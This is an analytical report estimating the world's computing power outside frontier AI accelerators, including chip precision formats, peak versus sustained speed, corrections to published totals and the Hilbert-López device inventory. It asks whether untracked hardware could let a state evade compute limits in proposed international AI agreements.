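# How much computing power exists outside frontier AI accelerators, and how much of it one state could use

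## What is being counted, and why it matters for AI agreements

Computing power is the rate at which machines do arithmetic. The usual unit is the floating-point operation per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a computing job is the total number of FLOP it requires, without the "per second".

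The world's computing power sits in billions of devices, and no official body adds it up. The best-documented part consists of frontier AI accelerators, which are recent data-center chips for AI work such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors or Google's current tensor processing units (TPUs). Everything else falls roughly into these classes:

- Server processors: the general-purpose chips (CPUs) in data centers that run websites, databases and business software.
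- PC processors: the CPUs of desktops and laptops, usually with a small graphics unit on the same chip.
- Consumer graphics cards: graphics processors (GPUs) for gaming PCs, close relatives of the accelerators that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI.
- Game consoles: standardized machines that sell in the tens of millions, each with a mid-range graphics unit.
- Phones and tablets: the most numerous class, though battery and heat hold each device back.
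- Older AI chips: data-center accelerators from before the H100, such as Nvidia's V100 and A100.
- Supercomputers without current AI chips: large machines for scientific simulation, mostly in the hands of governments and universities.

The amount of computing power outside frontier AI accelerators matters because several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI and enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. If untracked hardware could do the same work, a state could use it to evade those limits.

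### Training runs and FLOP

A current AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers (its parameters) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers find good values for these numbers by training. They feed the network examples, measure the error in its output, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Treaty drafters need a wider definition. In Article II of a model treaty on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "training run" covers any process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including later fine-tuning of a finished model and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards.

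By a common rule of thumb, training a large language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, two to compute the output and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This total doesn't depend on the hardware, so a limit in FLOP applies equally to a thousand chips working for a month and thirty thousand working for a day, which in principle do the same amount of training.

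Regulators also like the measure because it tracks the capabilities they worry about. The most capable models tend to have the largest training runs, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability in its *Summary* of a paper on verifying AI agreements. The proxy is imperfect because algorithms improve, so a given number of FLOP produces a better model each year.

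The count also needs a rule about precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, because chips run faster on shorter numbers. Under *Article II*, a developer counts the higher of two figures: the total operations in the format the run used, or their 16-bit equivalent. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore speeds up a run without lowering its counted total.

### Why the proposals track AI chips

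An agreement on AI training needs something inspectors can count. They can count chips, which are physical objects, and a frontier training run takes thousands of them. Software and research ideas are harder to count because software is easily copied and people can carry ideas in their heads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) bases its case for verification on the physical nature of chips and the number required, adding that they are expensive and specialized.

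Their supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that frontier accelerators need, and that TSMC has no rival of comparable scale in the advanced packaging these chips require. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI, which compiles data on AI models and hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

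Tracking chips from the factory works better than searching for them later. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify a facility with about 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive external features. MIRI also recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because many data centers don't train AI.

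Only some of this reasoning applies to ordinary hardware. TSMC also makes the processors for many phones and PCs, using the same ASML machines, so a monitor at the factory gate could in principle count those too. But laptops and gaming cards don't need the scarce memory or packaging. Billions of people own ordinary devices, most of which left the factory years ago.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

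Scher and colleagues work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training, restricts some kinds of AI research, and verifies both. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Its numerical limits are these:

| What the limit applies to | Size | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
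| A training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |
| A cluster of AI chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | must be registered and kept in a monitored facility |

The ban would cover models well below the current frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so developers could no longer train either from scratch. The drafters say they set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale of training dangerous capabilities appear, and a limit that is too high could do enormous damage. They expect negotiators to revisit the numbers.

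An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which *Article II* sets for treaty purposes at 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly the budget of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The drafters chose sixteen to avoid affecting most household and personal use. That number also fits the training limits rather well. At peak throughput, the highest rate in a chip's specification, sixteen H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP in about two years (author's calculation). Real work runs slower than peak, so both would take longer in practice.

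In the draft, a group of chips above that size is a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network on the same job. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building qualify, as does every supercomputer, according to the examples in *Article II*. In April 2026 MIRI added a second criterion, more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, to make secret training across many small sites harder, as it explained in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

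These definitions use numerical thresholds, but they don't make fully clear how much ordinary hardware they cover. The model treaty defines "AI chips" as chips designed primarily for AI, but the term includes GPUs, with no exception for gaming cards, and "may" include hardware designed for other purposes that can be effectively repurposed. A bracketed note leaves the exact wording to an annex that does not yet exist. Under a broad reading, a large internet café would count as a covered cluster. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100-equivalents would be about 50 to 160 machines (author's calculation). That ratio fits a PC with a strong gaming card, but the gap is much larger for an ordinary office laptop.

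Other drafters have set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would both require a license from 10^25 FLOP and ban training only above 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's figure. Both also regulate hardware by speed, *A Narrow Path* from 10^17 FLOP/s and *Keep the Future Human* from 10^18. If those speeds refer to 16-bit arithmetic, they equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s (author's calculation).

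### An open question

MIRI's March 2026 summary on verification covers hardware outside AI data centers in one sentence, which says that most CPUs and most GPUs outside data centers are too weak to require monitoring for now, though states will have to widen the definition of AI hardware as algorithms improve. MIRI gives no calculation to support this. The claim is hard to dispute for a single chip, but a government that intended to break an agreement would consider using a very large number of chips, and the claim does not settle what it could do with them.

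Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave to further research whether consumer GPUs and CPUs could also be used to violate an agreement. They judge that inspectors could keep every monitored facility within the rules, but only if the chips are AI accelerators, because older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security features. They also expect the question of other chips to become more pressing, since better algorithms and training methods that need less bandwidth would let a prohibited run fit on consumer GPUs and scattered machines.

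The people who have worked hardest on verification have treated hardware other than frontier AI accelerators as negligible or left it for others to deal with. They may be right that it is negligible. Checking this requires a total for that hardware, an estimate of how much of it could work on a single job, and a benchmark to compare that amount with.

### The largest known training run and the stock of AI chips

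The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is five hundred times the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban and half the limit that Aguirre and Miotti prefer. Epoch had published no larger estimate by September 2026. Some closed models of 2026 may well have used more, because companies that keep their models closed seldom disclose training compute, and Epoch finds that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run on that trend one year after Grok 4 would need about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP (author's extrapolation).

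The standard figure for the stock of AI chips also comes from Epoch AI. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the estimate covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch works from company revenues, disclosures and analysts' reports. It counts chips when they are delivered, which may be before they are switched on, and does not subtract retired chips.

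Epoch's H100-equivalent differs slightly from the treaty's. Epoch compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit precision, which for the H100 is 1,979 TFLOP/s according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The choice of precision seldom matters when comparing recent AI chips, since most of them double their speed when the number of bits halves. Older and general-purpose chips often do not, so the unit is unreliable outside the class of chips Epoch chose it for.

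The January figure is already out of date. Koopmanschap and Barten use 20.2 million, from Epoch's data on who owns the chips. They call these "chips", though the number makes more sense as H100-equivalents. The business writer Gennaro Cuofano gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025 in the newsletter *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano 2026), a weaker source. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which covers findings up to November 2026, gives no new total, but it reports that 8-bit capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year and that the TPUs Broadcom shipped between July and September 2026 alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents. Applying the 2.6-fold growth to a stock of 15 to 20 million at the end of 2025 gives roughly 40 to 50 million for the end of 2026 (author's extrapolation). The published 15 million is firmer and is best used as a baseline, with its date stated.

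The baseline overlaps slightly with the "other hardware" because Epoch AI's count starts in 2022 and includes the last years of high A100 sales. Epoch's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about a million A100s and A800s (a version for the Chinese market), equivalent to about 320,000 H100s (author's sum). That is about 2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in the baseline, too little to distort a comparison.

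At 16-bit precision, 15 million H100s have a combined peak of about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Suppose a state could assemble other hardware with a thousandth of that peak, equivalent to 15,000 H100s. Running at peak speed, this hardware would pass MIRI's 10^24 FLOP threshold in 19 hours but would need about thirteen months to match the compute used to train Grok 4 (author's calculation).

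## How numeric precision and real-world speed change the total

The comparison with Grok 4 assumed 16-bit arithmetic and chips running at peak speed, but neither assumption is reliable for other hardware. An H100 does 58 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as its ordinary circuits do on 64-bit ones, and a real training run gets well under the peak speed in any format. Published totals for the world's computing power often mix these measures, which is part of why they disagree.

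### Bits, formats and matrix units

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that holds its digits. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, which scientific simulations need because small rounding errors grow over billions of steps. A 32-bit number carries about seven, enough for most graphics. Neural networks tolerate much less precision. The usual 16-bit training format, bfloat16 (BF16), has the same exponent range as a 32-bit number but carries only two or three digits. The H100 added two 8-bit formats. One has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and the other has five and two, which NVIDIA (2022) describes as a trade between precision and range.

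Chips process shorter numbers faster because the multipliers take up less space and the same memory connection can carry more numbers per second. On recent AI chips, halving the number of bits typically doubles the rate. Tirumala and Wong (2024) report that each processing block in Blackwell, the generation after the H100, completes 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 bits and 16,384 at 4 bits.

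A larger gain comes from matrix units. A processor's ordinary circuits multiply pairs of numbers, one pair at a time or in short rows. A matrix unit multiplies two small grids of numbers and adds the result to a third, reusing each number it loads many times. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication of this kind. NVIDIA introduced its matrix units, called tensor cores, with the V100. Intel now builds a similar unit, called AMX, into its server CPUs.

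The table gives peak rates for four chips in trillions of operations per second.

| | Server CPU (Xeon 8480+) | Gaming card (RTX 5090) | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary circuits | 3.6 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 34 |
| 64-bit, matrix units | none | none | 19.5 | 67 |
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 7.2 | 105 | 19.5 | 67 |
| TF32, matrix units | none | 105 | 156 | 495 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 115 | 210 | 312 | 990 |
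| 8-bit integers, matrix units | 229 | 838 | 624 | 1,979 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.35 |

The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's February 2023 data sheet and are for the SXM version, the faster of the two then on sale. The A100 figures, for the 80-gigabyte SXM version, come from NVIDIA's 2021 data sheet. The gaming card's figures come from NVIDIA's paper on its Blackwell graphics chips, except the 64-bit rate, which comes from a third-party list, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. The CPU figures are this report's calculation for a 56-core Intel chip at its base clock of 2 gigahertz. Each core can do 32 operations per cycle at 64 bits, 64 at 32 bits, 1,024 at 16 bits and 2,048 on 8-bit integers. The actual clock speed varies with load, so the CPU figures are approximate.

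TF32 is an NVIDIA format that takes up 32 bits in memory, but the tensor cores use only 19 of them when they multiply. Despite the name, a TF32 rate is therefore not a 32-bit rate in the usual sense.

The chips' ranking changes from row to row. An A100 is six times as fast as the gaming card at 64 bits but only a fifth as fast at 32. At 16 bits it is 50% faster, and on 8-bit integers it is slower. The gaming card counts as 1.6 H100s at 32 bits and about a fifth of one at 16 (author's calculations). Converting the same stock of gaming cards into H100-equivalents can therefore give totals that differ by a factor of more than seven, depending on the precision used.

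### Dense and sparse ratings

Manufacturers often list a sparse rate for matrix units that is double the ordinary, dense rate. The sparse rate applies when at least two of every four neighboring parameters in the network are zero. The chip then skips the zeros and finishes in half the time, but the rating still includes the skipped multiplications. A developer has to prune a network into this pattern first, and NVIDIA notes that the feature helps more readily in running a finished model than in training one. Dense rates are the right ones for a training estimate. Epoch AI uses them for its H100-equivalents, and so in effect does the model treaty, whose 990 TFLOP/s is the H100's dense 16-bit rate.

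Sparse rates still get into estimates because they are the most prominently published. The H100 data sheet lists only sparse rates for most tensor-core formats, with a footnote that dense rates are half as high. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which is the card's sparse 4-bit rate and sixteen times its dense 16-bit rate for training.

On gaming cards, speed also depends on how many bits the matrix units use for the running sum when they add up products. They can use 16 or 32, and training generally needs 32. Using 32 halves the RTX 5090's 16-bit rate from 419 to 210 TFLOP/s, and the table uses the lower figure. NVIDIA's own figures for the older RTX 4090 are inconsistent. For 8-bit floating-point numbers with a 32-bit running sum, its 2022 paper gives 661 TFLOP/s, while the later Blackwell paper gives 330.

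Comparisons between chip generations can also mix precisions. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at 15 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) and calls this 7.5 times the H100's rate. The 15 petaFLOP/s is for dense 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support, and the ratio is correct only against the H100's dense 8-bit rate.

### The Chip Letter's factor of eight

The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 newsletter article, shows how such details can change a conclusion. It compared the computing power of the H100s that NVIDIA expected to ship that year with what already existed in public clouds. It left out consumer devices and private data centers, so its "existing base" covered only part of the world's computing power. The article described its estimates as very broad and invited corrections.

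The first comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic for both new and existing hardware, though the figures for both are rough estimates. The article assumes 550,000 H100s of the slower PCIe version, at 26 TFLOP/s each, for a total of about 14 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s). It estimates the existing capacity at 15 exaFLOP/s for cloud CPUs, based on a self-described wild guess about the number of servers, plus at most 10 exaFLOP/s for older GPUs, mainly A100s. One year's H100s therefore add more than half of the existing capacity.

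For AI work, the article then switches to tensor-core speed, using 756 TFLOP/s per H100, which brings the new chips to about 400 exaFLOP/s. For the existing base, it doubles the 64-bit total, assuming that a chip runs twice as fast at 32 bits, and gets less than 50 exaFLOP/s. The factor of eight comes from comparing these two totals.

The article's calculation has two errors. It uses 756 TFLOP/s, which is the sparse TF32 rate, instead of the dense rate of 378 TFLOP/s. It also leaves out the A100s' tensor cores. Ten exaFLOP/s at 64 bits corresponds to about 1.03 million A100s, which supply 161 exaFLOP/s at their dense TF32 rate of 156 TFLOP/s, compared with the article's figure of 20 exaFLOP/s. A million A100s is believable because Epoch's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about the same number, although some of those chips shipped during 2023 itself.

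The table redoes the sum step by step (author's calculations, in exaFLOP/s).

| | New H100s | Existing A100s | Existing cloud CPUs | New chips relative to existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, as published | 14 | 10 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Low precision, as published | 416 | 20 | 30 | 8 |
| H100s at the dense rate | 208 | 20 | 30 | 4 |
| Both generations at the dense TF32 rate | 208 | 161 | 30 | 1.1 |
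| Both generations at the dense 16-bit rate | 416 | 322 | 30 | 1.2 |

The factor of eight falls to about 1.1. Correcting for sparsity halves it, and treating the A100s like the H100s removes most of the rest. If all the new chips were the faster SXM version, the ratio would be 1.4. If only half as many A100s existed, it would be 1.9. The corrected result is still remarkable, because one product in one year roughly matched the public cloud's AI capacity as the article counted it. But that only doubles the capacity, and most of the existing capacity is in older AI chips.

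The CPUs' share also depends heavily on the format. They account for 60% of the existing base at 64 bits but only 9% in the dense 16-bit row. The 9% figure is based on the assumption that the cloud's CPUs had no matrix units, which was true of most servers in 2023. Newer CPUs with AMX matrix units would raise that share.

### A total of 30 million H100s

The blog post *the singularity* (2025) put the world's artificial computation in mid-2025, including phones, CPUs and GPUs, at the equivalent of 30 million H100s. At 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s each in BF16, that is 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The post gives no derivation for the 30 million, but it uses the estimate to compare human computing with the copying of DNA in living cells, for which a rough figure is enough.

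The published total again uses the sparse rate per chip. At the dense 16-bit rate, 30 million H100s come to 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, half the published 6 × 10^22. A factor of two hardly matters for a comparison with the biosphere, but it matters more when estimating the computing power outside AI accelerators by subtracting the known part from the total. Epoch's 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips come to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s at the dense rate. Subtracting them leaves 4.5 × 10^22 for all other hardware with the published total and 1.5 × 10^22 with the corrected one (author's calculation), so a twofold error in the total becomes a threefold error in the remainder. Neither remainder is a usable estimate, because the 30 million is a guess and Epoch's figure dates from about half a year later, but any estimate of other hardware by subtraction will magnify errors in the same way.

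### Why different measures do not add up

Older surveys of computing power count instructions per second. An instruction is one command to a processor, and the amount of arithmetic it performs varies widely. An instruction that fetches a number from memory or compares two integers does no floating-point work. On the Xeon in the table, a single instruction can multiply and add eight pairs of 64-bit numbers, which is 16 FLOP, and one instruction to the matrix unit performs 16,384 (author's calculation). There is therefore no fixed ratio of FLOP to instructions, and any conversion has to be based on the hardware of a particular period.

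Supercomputer rankings use Linpack, a benchmark that times a machine as it solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A Linpack score is therefore a sustained rate at high precision, whereas the figures for AI chips are mostly peak rates at low precision. *The singularity* compares the two. It puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP over some 100 days, and it credits a cluster that can do this with 50 times the effective compute of El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the June 2025 list at 1.74 exaFLOP/s. The post anticipates objections to this comparison, and there is reason to object. The training run averages 23 exaFLOP/s, which is 13 times El Capitan's score, and even that smaller gap is mostly due to the difference in precision. H100 systems achieve 55 to 59 TFLOP/s per chip on Linpack, so a machine of H100s with El Capitan's score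 would contain about 30,000 of them. Its dense 16-bit peak would be 30 exaFLOP/s, more than GPT-4.5's training needed on average (author's calculations).

The factor for converting 64-bit performance to 16-bit depends on the type of chip. The dense 16-bit rate is about 15 times the best 64-bit rate for an H100, 16 times for an A100, 32 times for a Xeon with AMX and nearly 130 times for an RTX 5090. For a CPU without a matrix unit, it is perhaps twice the 64-bit rate. A total therefore has to be split by chip type before it is converted. The same is true for 8-bit operations, but some chips, such as the A100, support these only on integers, so their 8-bit rates don't carry over directly to 8-bit floating-point training.

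More careful work also mixes units. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) adds a 32-bit total for GPUs to a BF16 total for Google's TPUs, on the grounds that the two formats cover the same range of values. The ranges do match, but the speeds differ. An A100 is 16 times as fast in BF16 as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Mixing the formats has little effect on the sum, because the TPUs contribute less than 1% of it. The 32-bit GPU total is a more serious problem because it leaves out the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI training.

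### Peak and sustained speed

All the rates in the chip table are peak rates. A chip reaches its peak only when every arithmetic circuit is busy in every clock cycle, but in practice the circuits spend much of their time waiting for data. For this reason, Epoch AI calls its own measure an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

Linpack scores come fairly close to theoretical peak because the benchmark consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. The Chip Letter gives the American supercomputer Frontier a score of 1.2 exaFLOP/s, about 70% of its theoretical peak of almost 1.7. H100 systems reach 82 to 88% of the chip's 64-bit matrix rate.

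Training a large model achieves a smaller share of peak speed. The usual measure is model FLOP utilization, which divides the arithmetic that training strictly requires by what the chips could do at peak in the same time. Meta, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported 38 to 43% of the 16-bit peak for a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model later that year, largely in 8-bit arithmetic. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 that matches its speed at both 16 and 8 bits. Each chip therefore sustained about 340 TFLOP/s, assuming six operations per parameter used per token, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak (author's calculation).

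At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the 15,000 H100-equivalents from the earlier example would take about two days to pass MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, instead of 19 hours. They would take more than two and a half years to match Grok 4, instead of thirteen months (author's calculation). Both examples come from well-connected data centers built for the purpose, and hardware scattered over many sites would run even further below its peak speed.

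Confusing peak with sustained speed also distorts estimates of how much of the world's hardware a training run occupies. AI Impacts divides the average training speed of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, by the peak speed of all GPUs and TPUs, and concludes that it used about 0.01% of the world's capacity. If PaLM's chips ran at 40% of peak, their share of the stock was two and a half times as large. In December 2024, AI Impacts noted on the page that its figures probably describe maximum rather than typical performance.

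The gap can be far wider for CPUs. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer built entirely from CPUs, achieves 82% of its peak on Linpack but 3% on HPCG, a benchmark that resembles many scientific programs and moves a lot of data for each calculation. For AI work, Intel's *Performance Index* reports that CPUs with AMX, a built-in matrix unit, fine-tuned a small language model up to 3.5 or 4 times as fast, depending on the task, as the previous generation did at 32 bits. That is far less than the difference in peak speed, since the matrix unit's 16-bit peak is 16 times the same chip's 32-bit peak. Data-center operators use "CPU utilization" to mean the share of time a processor is busy, which doesn't show how close it comes to its peak, because a web server can be busy all day and do almost no floating-point arithmetic.

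The main reason for these losses is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers means moving six bytes for each operation, two numbers in and one out. At 3.35 terabytes per second, an H100 can do no more than 0.56 TFLOP/s of this work, less than a thousandth of its peak. Multiplying two large matrices moves less data per operation because it uses each number many times. For square matrices of n rows, it takes about n/3 operations per byte moved. An H100 needs 295 operations per byte to reach its peak, so the matrices must have about 900 rows. The RTX 5090 needs 117 operations per byte and the Xeon about 370 (author's calculations). The CPU's matrix unit is the hardest of the three to keep supplied with data, which fits the modest speed-up Intel measured.

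A chip's memory capacity also affects its speed. The A100 came with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and in NVIDIA's own test the 80-gigabyte version trained a recommendation model up to three times as fast as the other. Both versions have identical arithmetic rates, so a total in FLOP/s counts them as equal.

### What a published total has to state

Any total for computing power should include its date, its precision, and whether the rates are dense or sparse and peak or sustained. If the total includes GPUs, it should also be labeled as referring to matrix units or ordinary circuits. For example, The Chip Letter's figure for new chips becomes "550,000 H100s shipping in 2023, TF32 on matrix units, dense, peak: 208 exaFLOP/s". Estimating how much training those chips could do requires a separate utilization figure for the same format.

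Official statistics can also lack these details. A reader's comment under the Chip Letter article quotes a press report that China's industry ministry had put the country's total computing power at 197 exaFLOP/s in August 2023. The quoted passage doesn't state the numeric precision. Reaching that total would take about 630,000 A100s at dense 16-bit rates, or about 20 million at 64 bits on ordinary circuits (author's calculation).

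## Counting every device: the inventory of 1986 to 2007

The most direct way to measure the world's computing power is to count the machines of each kind, multiply each count by the speed of one such machine, and add up the results. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011), is the only comprehensive published inventory of this kind. Hilbert and López estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. Hilbert estimated that this was more than 25,000 times the capacity of Watson, the IBM computer that competed on *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

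To measure information technology as a whole, Hilbert and López tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007. Most of these store or transmit information, from vinyl records to satellite television, and only 17 do computing (author's count). For those 17, they drew on about 300 of their more than 1,100 sources, including the TOP500 list of supercomputers, speed tables compiled by individual enthusiasts and academics, and manufacturers' specifications. The study appeared in *Science*, and within a week Leitl (2011) had posted its text to a mailing list on computer clusters, in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*.

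### From device counts to a world total

Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, describe the calculation as a sum of products:

capacity = number of devices × performance per device, added up over all classes of device

For example, the inventory lists 3.4 billion mobile phones in 2007, with a combined capacity of 3.7 × 10^11 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). That is an average of about 110 MIPS per phone (author's calculation).

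The stock in any year includes both old and new machines, so Hilbert and López add up the devices from earlier years and give each year's devices their own speed. They interpolated gaps in a series and looked for a reasonable middle value when sources disagreed. For countries without data, they used one of two typical profiles, one for the mostly rich members of the OECD and one for the rest of the world.

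In the second part of their 2012 article, Hilbert and López explain that they chose MIPS as the unit because most speed records from the 1980s and 1990s use it. The main alternative for ordinary processors, the SPEC benchmarks, changed every few years and so could not support a long series. Hilbert and López rated most machines by Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program that does integer and text operations and no floating-point arithmetic. They converted the figures for supercomputers and graphics chips, whose makers and users quote FLOP/s, to MIPS.

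The total covers only hardware. Better software lets the same machine do more useful work, but measuring that gain would have required statistics on which algorithms the world's computers run and how often, and none existed. The paper acknowledges that its estimates for computation have a weaker basis than those for storage and communication, which have an accepted unit, the bit.

### General-purpose and application-specific computers

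Hilbert and López divided computers into general-purpose ones, whose users direct what they do, and application-specific ones. The general-purpose group contains PCs, game consoles, mobile phones and handheld organizers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, and pocket calculators. An application-specific computer, such as the controller in a microwave oven, sits inside another device and carries out a fixed kind of task. The user may choose among settings but can't change the program.

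They put graphics chips in the second group because they classified them by their purpose of displaying the right picture on a screen. This was reasonable for most of the period, when few people used the chips for anything else. But it greatly affects the results, because graphics chips made up 97% of application-specific capacity in 2007.

The table gives the totals in instructions per second. The shares for 1993 and 2000 are the author's calculation.

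| | 1986 | 1993 | 2000 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| Both groups together | 7.3 × 10^14 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.96 × 10^20 |
| General-purpose share | 41% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

The fall from 41% to 3% is largely due to the rise of graphics chips. In 1986 microcontrollers, the simple chips that run appliances and machines, supplied 90% of application-specific capacity. Graphics chips overtook them in the mid-1990s. By 2007 graphics chips accounted for about 94% of the inventory's total capacity and had, on paper, 44 times the combined capacity of the PC processors they ran alongside (author's calculations).

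Some of that gap may come from the unit. Dhrystone runs ordinary code, which leaves a PC processor's parallel arithmetic circuits mostly idle, whereas a graphics chip's FLOP/s rating counts all of its parallel circuits. If the conversion to MIPS overrated graphics chips tenfold, the general-purpose share in 2007 would be 21% instead of 3% (author's calculation). The inventory also leaves out many kinds of embedded chip, and counting them would lower the share. Hilbert and López included only three prominent groups (graphics chips, microcontrollers, and the signal processors in phones, cameras and modems) because they wanted to show that application-specific capacity was larger than general-purpose capacity and growing faster. The evidence for that conclusion is good, but the exact 3% is much less certain.

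Most of the 97% that Hilbert and López classed as application-specific was graphics hardware, which programmers can repurpose. Naik (2014), in unvetted research notes for MIRI, misread the term as meaning custom chips that cannot easily switch to other work, and cited the 3% as evidence that such chips dominated. In 2007, the last year of the inventory, NVIDIA released CUDA, a programming system that let its graphics chips run general calculations, and today's AI accelerators descend from those chips. Anyone looking for hardware that could train a neural network would therefore start with the application-specific group.

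### Growth

The 2011 paper reports that general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year and application-specific capacity by 83%, while the 2012 article reports 61% and 86%. The lower rates are per person, as the text that Leitl posted makes clear, although the paper's abstract omits this. The higher rates fit the growth of the totals in the table (author's calculation). The two pairs differ because world population grew by about 1.5% a year over the period. Per person, general-purpose capacity doubled every 18 months and application-specific capacity every 14.

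General-purpose capacity grew unevenly, by about 47% a year from 1986 to 1993, 82% from 1993 to 2000, and 56% from 2000 to 2007. Application-specific capacity roughly doubled every year in that last period (author's calculations).

The leading device changed too. Pocket calculators made up 41% of general-purpose capacity in 1986. PCs made up 86% by 2000, but their share fell to 66% by 2007 because game consoles had reached 25%. Hilbert and López mention that some scientists were by then building clusters of consoles as a substitute for supercomputers.

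### Installed and effective capacity

All the totals so far are for installed capacity, which is what the machines could do if they all ran at their rated speed around the clock. Effective capacity is the part that people use. Installed capacity can be ten or more times larger, and devices rank differently on the two measures.

Hilbert and López explain the difference using internet connections, for which they had the best data. If every subscriber in 2007 had used the full advertised speed all day, the year's traffic would have been 13,600 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes). People reported being online for an average of 1.6 hours a day, which reduces the figure to 907 exabytes. The main networks carried only about 68 exabytes, because people spend most of their time online reading or typing, when little data passes through the connection.

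For computers they could take only the first of these steps. They multiplied each class's installed capacity by the share of the day its users report spending with the machine, and called the result "effective gross capacity". A net figure would count only the time when a processor works at full capacity, but they had no statistics on that. The gross figure therefore counts a PC as fully used even when someone is slowly writing a letter on it.

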